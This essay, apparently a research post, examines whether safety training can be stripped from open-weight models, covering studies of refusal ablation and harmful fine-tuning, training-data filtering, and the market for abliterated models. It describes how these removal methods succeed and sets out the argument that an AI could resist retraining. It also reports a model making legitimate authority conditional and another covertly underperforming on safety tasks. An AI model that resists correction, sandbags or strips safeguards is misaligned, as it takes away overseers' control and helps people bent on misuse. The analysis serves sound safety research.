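A defence against one method of removal may also do little against another. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the same safety-pretraining project in *Deep Ignorance*, and found that versions trained on filtered text were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Young cites tests of ablation against defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. Ablation still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time when the attacker could choose the best of 96 attempts. It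 succeeded 99% of the time without any defence. If a model's values were keeping its behaviour stable, one would expect some resistance to both methods.

### Knowledge a model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues mainly studied a different safeguard, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

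These models had never learned to refuse anything. They were safe because they lacked knowledge of the subject filtered out of their training data. When the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer to a question about that subject, they used it much as an unfiltered model did.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts, and a model can learn either from almost any text.

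Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against the unwanted knowledge as well as filtering it out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text, then resumed ordinary training on everything else. They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical text a model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about one billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after both methods, a twentyfold increase. For their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold.

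But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the larger model saw in pretraining. Filtering alone also seems far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. However, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical writing, which a model can probably get better at partly by picking up vocabulary and style. At their two largest model sizes, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after it was fine-tuned well past the point where it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model.

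### Telling the reasons apart

To find out why a model's good behaviour was hard to remove, researchers could try other removal methods, give the model any information it lacks, and observe what it does when there is nothing to refuse.

| Why removal failed | After a different or stronger edit | With the missing information supplied | With nothing to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds to its values | It still tends to resist | It still declines to help | It still avoids causing harm |
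| Refusal depends on many parts of the network | It starts to comply | Nothing changes, since it already had the knowledge | It may or may not avoid harm |
| The model never learned the knowledge | It is willing but unable to help | It helps | It may or may not avoid harm |

OpenAI's model partly fits the first row, because most of its good behaviour outside medicine survived harmful fine-tuning. The small model with safety pretraining fits the second row better, although nobody has shown how its refusals work. The filtered models clearly belong in the third row.

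Even if a model kept its values under harmful fine-tuning, this would not establish that good values are an attractor, a state that capable systems move towards and return to after being disturbed. OpenAI measured how far harmful fine-tuning moved the model, but not whether it later recovered without help. The developers had also rewarded the values that lasted. If reinforcement learning entrenches whatever it rewards, the result shows that good values can last, but not that capable systems tend towards them.

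To test this, researchers could reward one model for the fifteen good traits and another for their opposites, then fine-tune each in the other direction with the same number of examples. If the good model lost 0.08 of its good conduct and the bad model lost 0.08 of its bad conduct, reinforcement learning would seem to entrench both equally. If the bad model instead lost 0.36 of its bad conduct, good values would seem easier to return to, as they would be if they were an attractor. A third model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would show how much of the resistance came from the special rewards.

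Baines and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison with their trading model, and the more egalitarian motive proved less durable. They taught another copy to pursue profit, then replaced 2% of its later examples with ones that favoured the charter. Its rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%, a smaller drop than the charter-trained copy's, from 90% to 13%. However, the rules of an invented trading company are a poor substitute for moral ideas that appear in most human writing, which might be much harder to remove.

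## Removal in larger and newer open models

Some models keep their good behaviour because researchers trained them to resist tampering. If capability brought stable good values, safety training would also become harder to remove from ordinary models as they improved, even if their developers did nothing new to protect them. Open-weight models have become much more capable since Llama 2, and several groups have measured how removal varies with model size and release date.

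The bolder view is that today's models already hold good values and that better models hold them more firmly. If so, safety training should be harder to remove from better models. Finding that pattern would not prove the view, but finding no trend would count against it.

### One edit, 24 models

The widest comparison by size appeared in July 2026. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same kind of ablation to 24 models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, which wants models that will help with authorised computer security tests. They therefore aimed to remove only refusals about hacking, and their results may not hold for attempts to remove every refusal.

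Model size did not determine how far refusal rates fell. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, the largest model, but not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, it fell by 38.9 points in the 8B model and only 1.4 in the 14B model. Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends on the particular model. Scores on exam questions barely changed in any of the models; the largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, in DeepSeek-V3.

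Their results nevertheless suggest a connection with size. Of the 12 models they class as highly susceptible, nine are among the 12 smallest, which have up to 16 billion parameters, and only three are among the 12 largest, which have 24 billion or more. The bolder view predicts a difference in this direction, but two of those three are DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the biggest models in the study. The difference also has a simpler explanation. Refusal in many modern models, especially very large ones, depends on more parts of the network, so a standard edit may miss some of them. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that other tools do remove Mistral-Large's refusals, though they do so on every subject.

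The best predictor was the type of safety training. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, typically lost about 30 points. Hadetskyi and colleagues give a range of 5 to 8 points for group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own replies. However, this group also includes Qwen3-8B, which lost 38.9 points. All the models in the group come from Alibaba. The two models that resisted most consistently come from Mistral, which does not disclose its method. Because method and developer are so closely tied, the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of other differences between developers.

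Removal can be selective, as it was with Kimi K2. On the researchers' own test, the model's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, but it still refused 44% of requests that invaded someone's privacy, 75% of those about violence and all of the handful about explicit content. The separation was less clean on published test questions, where refusals about cybercrime fell only from 88% to 51%. If a single concern about harm had produced all these refusals through one mechanism, removing the refusals about hacking should have weakened the rest about equally. Kimi K2 seems to have learned to refuse at least partly subject by subject, though a general concern could also work through separate mechanisms.

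### Older and newer releases

Young compared an older and a newer model from the same developer in each of five pairs, which removes some of the differences between families. Young ran the same automated search for an effective edit on every model, with a fixed number of attempts and a limit on how far the edit could change the model's responses to harmless requests. A judging model then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model refused.

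Young used two families of methods. Direction-based methods erase one or more refusal directions. The other method, which he ran once per model in the main comparison, looks for any change to the weights that makes the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, with the direction-based results averaged:

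| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based methods | After the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, newer models refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. With the other method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some newer models refused more after the edits only because they had refused more to begin with. In the smallest pair, for example, the newer model refused 16.4 points more before any edit and 17.3 points more afterwards. The newer Mistral model also started with far more refusals than its predecessor, but had no more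 after the edits.

Chance also accounts for some of the variation. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair, refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points and once by 25. The 14.2-point increase under the second method disappeared. Only the increase for OLMo under direction-based methods was clearly larger than this noise, however he estimated it.

Even that increase is poor evidence of firmer values, because the second method removed refusals from both OLMo models about equally well, leaving the older one refusing 13.3% of the requests and the newer one 10.8%. The increase may have a cause unrelated to values. Young suggests, but did not test, that the newer model learned to begin its refusals in more varied ways, which can make removing a single direction less effective.

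The two methods differed even more on Gemma-4-31B. The original model refused 89.3% of the requests. It refused 90.1% after one direction-based method and 0.6% after the second. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that Google had found a way to prevent the removal of safety training.

### Fine-tuning small and large models

Results are more uniform for fine-tuning than for ablation. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They tried 40 variations of each kind on every model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one method scored 18% on the test, down from 59%, and a model that damaged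 may be of little use even if it agrees to everything.

The researchers measured harm with Souly and colleagues' scorer, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the most harmful response. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The models with seven or eight billion parameters that lacked this training reached 0.86 to 0.90.

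Early tests on larger models gave similar results. After the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. Because a refusal scores 0, an average of 0.93 means the larger Llama refused at most about 7% of the requests. Its higher score may reflect better answers rather than greater willingness, but neither explanation suggests that it resisted more.

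Hossain and colleagues also compared finished models with the base models they were made from. If post-training gave models values that withstand tampering, the finished models should have been less harmful than their base models after tampering. The Qwen3 models generally were, partly because they gave worse answers to harmful requests. The finished Llama 3 models ended up slightly more harmful than their base models, refusing about as often but giving better answers.

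### Why larger stripped models are more dangerous

Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safety training is more dangerous in larger models. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and a range of Qwen 2.5 models. The result mainly concerns what the models know rather than how strong their values are.

Because removal hardly changes knowledge, the increase in their danger score (knowledge times compliance), which they call the safety gap, is roughly

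gap = K × (C₁ − C₀)

Here K is the share of knowledge questions answered correctly, and C₀ and C₁ are the compliance rates before and after removal. K rose from about 0.55 in the smallest Llama model to about 0.85 in the largest. If removal raised compliance from 0.05 to 0.95 in both models, the gap would be about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) for the small model and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.90) for the large one. The large model would have become more dangerous than the small one, even though both had lost their refusals equally easily.

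If larger models had firmer values, this score could still have reflected them through lower compliance after removal. With the same numbers, the largest model's compliance would have had to be about 0.63 to cancel its advantage in knowledge. The gap grew with size in both families, so lower compliance did not offset the growth in knowledge, though the combined score could hide a smaller effect.

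Before Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safety training, the danger score stayed roughly level as knowledge rose, which means that larger models generally refused a little more often. One 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and complied much more readily. After the removal, the extra refusals no longer kept the danger score level. Someone who tested only the released versions might have taken those refusals as a sign of improving values.

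### The largest open models

OpenAI tested removing refusals from gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further reinforcement learning to reward compliance. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test. Reblitz-Richardson had found no single direction that controlled refusal in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so again, resistance to one removal method does not reliably predict resistance to another.

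The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and at least a million dollars for computing. That budget covers the whole effort, and they do not report the cost of removing the refusals alone. The retrained model refused almost nothing, so the limit on harm came from its abilities. It beat human experts on one set of written questions about biological threats, where the released model had scored 0 because it refused to answer. But it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and overall it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

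OpenAI, the model's developer, ran this test itself. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and noted that OpenAI had published results for a version with only the refusals removed. But OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model's abilities count as high risk, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the conclusion.

Hadetskyi and colleagues provide independent results for some larger models. They report that publicly available versions of Kimi K2 stripped of safety training refuse between 0% and 20% of harmful requests on every subject tested. Their own experiments on all 24 models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, took about 600 hours of processor time. This would cost about $1,200 at $2 an hour, the price implied by the estimate for training Olmo 3.

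The evidence is thinner for the newest releases. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) warns that ablation at the largest scale is uncertain and can damage a model's performance. It says that nobody outside the developers knew that month whether the newest models would resist ablation. The article also reports that, in one test, two models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, but this result does not show what would happen to a model as large as Kimi K3.

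Kimi K3 had few refusals to remove when it came to offensive hacking. The British and American government institutes for AI testing examined the model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped with such tasks without objection, even though no one had tampered with it. It was also the most capable open-weight model at them. This fits poorly with the bolder view, which suggests that the most capable open model would be among the most careful. But a model can help with hacking for legitimate reasons, and Moonshot may not have trained it to refuse.

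### What else changes as models improve

The models in each of these comparisons differ in more than capability. In Young's pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one, and the two also differed in training data, post-training and often architecture. The newer Qwen models were smaller than their predecessors. Gemma and OLMo models have a design feature that makes ablation incomplete. When Young corrected one direction-based method for this, the refusal rate fell by a further 19.9 points in the newer Gemma but only 4.2 points in the older one, so the uncorrected edit had been less complete in the newer model. The correction also lowered the newer Gemma's score on tests of ability by 21.4 points.

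Confounding can also work in the other direction, by hiding a benefit of capability. If capability makes good behaviour firmer, but developers in a hurry give their best models less safety training, the two effects could cancel, and removal would look equally easy at every level of capability. Larger models tended to rebound faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments, which makes a hidden benefit less likely, though the models tested were well short of today's best.

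The increase for Gemma under direction-based methods came entirely from requests for malicious code. The newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal on those requests and 6.8 points less on the others. A developer that adds refusals about hacking can make a new model look more resistant overall even if it has changed only in that area.

A fixed search also measures something different from the effort a determined person would need. As an invented example, suppose that two models each start by refusing 90% of harmful requests, and that the rate after n attempts at finding a good edit is

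R(n) = 90% × e^(−n/T)

where T is 20 for the older model and 40 for the newer one. After 100 attempts the older model refuses 0.6% of requests and the newer one 7.4%, which looks like a real gain in safety. To get the newer model down to 5%, however, a person needs about 116 attempts instead of 58. In Young's study, 100 attempts with a direction-based method took a median of 18 minutes on one processor, so at that speed the gain amounts to about ten extra minutes.

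Results from outside the study suggest that Young's search often stopped early. His best version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0% of the harmful requests, while a version someone else published refused 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the newer model in the one pair with a clear increase, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. Each public version's average score on ability tests was within a point of the original model's. The public versions departed further from the originals' normal answers than Young's did, but many users would accept that.

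Defences can look strong for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence on Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weak form of harmful fine-tuning, and the harm score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. No defence they tuned in this way kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

A better measure would be the least effort needed to bring a model's refusals below a set level while preserving most of its abilities. Researchers would then compare models that differ in little besides capability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come close, because the company made the newer model only by fine-tuning the older one, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 is so much better at programming and at finding security flaws that Z.ai delayed publishing its weights for safety testing. If removing GLM-5.3's safety training took much more effort than removing GLM-5.2's,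 size or pretraining could not explain the difference. Researchers would still have to rule out a change in safety training, for example by giving both models the same additional safety training before trying to remove it.

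## More capable systems: could they resist removal, and would that stop misuse?

In the removal experiments so far, the model had no way to influence whether it was changed. A far more capable system might understand that its safety training was being removed and try to prevent it, in which case today's open models would be a poor guide to what would happen. But it would still need some way to act, and whether it has one depends largely on who controls its weights.

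### Reasons to expect resistance

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that an agent has a reason to protect its goals. He imagines an agent that loves books and faces a change that would make it enjoy burning them. The agent would find that result terrible by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom likewise lists keeping one's goals among the aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.

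An agent that reasons this way judges both futures by the goal it has now. Let K be how well that goal fares if the agent keeps it, L how well it fares if someone changes it, p the probability that resistance succeeds, and c the cost of resisting. Resistance is worthwhile when

p × (K − L) > c

With the invented values K = 100, L = 20 and c = 10, the agent should resist if it thinks its chance of success is above one in eight. This is as true of a paperclip maximiser as of a kind agent, so goal preservation would make good values last but wouldn't make them more likely to arise. An agent that valued accepting correction would count defying its developers as a further downside, so it might let them change it but try to stop a thief from doing so.

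The agent would also have to understand its situation, and the best closed models already understand a good deal about theirs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an experiment in which the model chose between improvements in its helpfulness and changes to its circumstances. It chose the changes 25% of the time. One of the changes it chose most often was for Anthropic to consult it about versions of itself with the safeguards removed. The researchers also let it edit the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. In 44% of the sessions, it made legitimate authority depend on Anthropic's official decisions instead of on whoever controls its weights.

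These are stated preferences, and the model also endorsed the document's main argument for accepting correction. It told interviewers that it would hedge criticism of Anthropic because its audience was also its trainer, which makes all its answers harder to interpret. Anthropic found it unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. A system trying to protect its goals during training would need both abilities.

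Resistance might not require any planning. In a more capable system, concern for people could be part of what makes the system good at its work, as a doctor's skill includes noticing what would hurt a patient. If the same mechanism produced both the concern and the skill, an edit that removed the concern would also remove some of the skill. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating refusal also damaged moral judgement. But a system could know what would hurt a patient without caring about it, so an edit might remove the concern and leave the skill intact.

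A reluctant model could also do poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model's ethical doubts were associated with worse work on some tasks, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. If a model stripped of its safety training quietly did harmful jobs badly, that would offer some protection, at least until its user noticed and trained it to do better.

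### What a model can do while someone changes it

A model isn't running while a program edits its weights on disk, so it can't resist the edit. In ablation, it runs only beforehand, when someone records its activations. A very capable model might recognise the requests as a test and process them in a misleading way. But it would not remember earlier attempts, and the person could try again with different requests. In the inequality above, p would be close to zero, so the system would have little reason to resist however much it valued its goals.

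Fine-tuning depends more on the model, because each step responds to the model's own predictions. The trainer normally supplies the reply, and training raises the probability q that the model gives to each word of it. The push on the score behind that probability is proportional to 1 − q, which is 0.999 for a harmful word with a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. So the more reluctant a model is, in the sense of giving harmful words a low probability, the harder training pushes it towards compliance.

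Any real resistance would have to come from how the rest of the network turns those pushes into changes in behaviour. For example, the changes might also damage useful abilities, or they might stay confined to the subject of the training examples. OpenAI's trait-trained model partly showed this confinement when it was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which harmed its medical answers more than its general behaviour.

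Reinforcement learning gives the model the most influence over its training, because it strengthens replies the model wrote. In a thousand attempts, a model that complies with one harmful request in a hundred gives the trainer about ten compliant replies to reward, while one that complies with one in a million will usually give none. A system that understood this could protect itself by never producing the behaviour the trainer wanted to reward. But the trainer can get around this by supplying the first compliant replies from another source. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to remove almost all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals.

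Recent results from a stronger open model are similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Ablation cut its refusal rate to 6%, and that of a lighter version to 14%. In a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos. On a harder test, it succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 never did. The same kind of edit that worked on the chat models of 2024 therefore removed most refusals from a model close to some of the best closed ones at hacking. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but the result agrees with most earlier ablations.

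### Frontier models without refusals

Outsiders cannot remove safety training from the best closed models, but developers keep helpful-only versions of them for testing. Anthropic describes its version as having no safeguards, and says that outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This suggests that the company makes the helpful-only version by leaving out part of the training rather than reversing it. If so, testing that version cannot show how hard it would be to remove safety training from a finished frontier model, though it can show whether such a model needs safety training to be competent.

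Anthropic tested how well the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to influence public opinion. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. In July, Anthropic had judged that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below what an autonomous influence operation would require. The fully trained Opus 5 continued to refuse.

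Skill at manipulation in a model without safety training is evidence against the idea that competence depends on good values. This evidence is not conclusive, because long projects with little supervision may require more judgement than a simulated campaign. Some earlier helpful-only models also had erratic or unpleasant characters, and a system like that might be less reliable over weeks of work unless its owners trained it to have a consistent character.

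Leading researchers doubt that present results are a good guide to systems far beyond human ability. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many current methods to break down once models are superhuman. Both are talking about methods for making AI safe, but the same doubt applies to methods for removing safety training.

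Garriga-Alonso expects progress to remain smooth enough for developers to learn from each model before they build the next. That is a reason for optimism about alignment, but it also implies that findings about removing safety training should carry over from one generation to the next. Anyone who argues from smooth progress that good behaviour will continue therefore needs a separate reason to expect removal to stop being cheap.

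### Who controls the weights

People who hold a model's weights can make as many copies as they like and throw away the ones that resist. If each attempt at removal has an independent probability s of working, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 0.05, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is about 95%. The system cannot learn from earlier attempts, because each one starts from the same file. After one success, the person can share the result, so others don't need to repeat the attempts.

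When a company offers a model only as a service, customers can send requests but cannot edit the weights, so they have to deal with whatever values the model has. Firm values would help prevent misuse that the company's filters and monitoring miss. They would be much less useful if someone stole the weights, because the thief could edit copies in private.

Goal preservation matters most if a system controls its own weights or the computers that store them. Such a system could keep backups, compare itself with a trusted copy to detect tampering, and block training that conflicted with its goals. It could keep its values whether they were good or bad, and if they were bad, its developers would have no way to correct them. It could resist people trying to repair it as well as people trying to remove its safety training, unless it could tell them apart and deferred to those repairing it.

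Mythos 5.1's edit about legitimate authority would permit Anthropic to retrain the model but give a thief no such right. On a thief's computer, however, the model could do little to enforce that rule except refuse to cooperate, and the thief could then try to remove the refusal.

Even if one copy of an open-weight model somehow gained control of the computers it ran on, it would have no power over the copies that other people had already downloaded. The possibility that a future system will protect its own values therefore gives little reassurance about misuse of open-weight models.

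### The spread and sale of stripped models

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew about tenfold between 2024 and the spring of 2026, to more than 6,000. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that people have used one automated tool to make more than 3,500 stripped models since late 2025, and that these have been downloaded 13 million times. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found hundreds of open models running online with their safeguards removed.

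It is harder to establish how people use these models, because most of the activity takes place on private computers. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for attacking a building, and that users on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. These are users' own claims, and they don't show how common serious misuse is.

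The largest open models need far more computing power than most people own, which limits who can run a version with its safety training removed. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, removes that limit by selling access to such versions. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Abliteration launched an ablated GLM-5.3 the month after Z.ai released the original, and advertised it for offensive hacking and other work that most models refuse. The company says the ablation didn't change the model's reasoning or programming abilities.

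Abliteration.ai's models still refuse to write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company also offers customers a moderation layer that lets them set their own limits and is working on ways to prevent violence, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Because it runs the model on its own servers, it could watch for abuse and ban customers, which the publisher of a model's weights cannot do. Selling access reaches people who could not run the model themselves, but it also creates a point where someone could impose controls.

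Sometimes a model has no refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. For a model like GLM-5.2, making refusals harder to remove would do little to prevent these kinds of misuse.

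### Security testing and its critics

Abliteration's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do to "move as fast as possible". Ordinary safeguards can hinder this work. Gizmodo reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. Samuel Hunter worries about how readily stripped models encourage violent plans, but he told the US public broadcaster NPR, in the WXXI News story, that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. SC Media reports that some security companies find stripped models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary ones.

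Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the removal tool behind the 3,500 models, told NPR that a few companies now decide what AI may discuss, and that power will become permanently entrenched if only powerful people have unrestricted models. This political argument has some force, because the companies that train refusals into their products also keep helpful-only versions without them.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the broader security argument that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws that a closed model's developer might miss. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and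 that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By August, about 270 companies and other organisations had signed.

The letter defends open-weight models but not the sale of versions with their safety training removed, though publishing weights makes such versions almost inevitable. Anthropic did not sign it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although it fears that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The two sides therefore disagree more about how capable a model can be before publishing it becomes too dangerous than about whether open models should exist.

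Critics of Abliteration object to the sale itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. Gizmodo notes that the federal scheme for testing new models before release is voluntary and exempts open-source models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. The comparison overstates the evidence, since ablation usually leaves much of a model's ordinary good behaviour and moral judgement intact. But his prediction doesn't depend on the comparison, because a pleasant assistant that helps anyone who asks can also help an attacker.

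Anthropic's products offer a compromise. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions on biology and computer security, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. This can give defenders much of what they want without giving it to everyone. It also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, which Weidmann objects to.

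### Misuse when good values are an attractor

Even if capable systems tend towards good values when they are free to learn and reflect, that tendency would not protect against people who take away that freedom. Someone who wants to misuse a system can keep its weights fixed, clear its memory after each task and delete any copy that objects.

In the toy model with attractors at 1 and −1, a system that someone moves from 1 to 0.2 will eventually return to 1, but after half a unit of time it has reached only 0.32. A user who reset it to 0.2 every half unit could keep it from ever rising above 0.32. To hinder misuse, the pull towards good values would have to act within a single task. For example, a system that reasons at length might conclude halfway through a harmful project that it should stop. That would make misuse harder, but the user could restart the task or train the system further.

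NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reached a similar conclusion about safeguards in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It found signs that the model withstood manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

People who believe in value attractors can accept all this, because their claim is about the values AI systems settle into by themselves. Garriga-Alonso accepts it and regards misuse as a limited danger. He argued in November 2025 that known techniques could already make much of the world's software far harder to attack. He considered biological weapons a more serious problem but thought language models did not yet help much with them, and he called for more investment in biological defences.

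His point about software still partly holds, since a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. His assessment of what models could do has held up less well. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mythos 5.1 is a closed model, but open ones are catching up in at least one dangerous field. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

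A more general reply is that well-behaved systems will outnumber those stripped of safety training and have more computing power. In hacking, the best closed models' lead of a few months over open ones could let defenders use them to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit those flaws with open models. But the lead is shrinking, and it helps only where people install the fixes in time. The reply works best for harms such as fraud and spam, where stopping 99% of attempts prevents most of the damage.

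It works much less well where one success could be catastrophic. Suppose each attack has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past the defences. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attacks succeeds is then about 63%, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at removal. With 1,000 attacks, it is about 10%. More well-behaved systems would help if they lowered each attack's chance of success, but reducing the number of people able to attempt one would also help. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models during pretraining could reduce that number even if the models' values remained easy to change.
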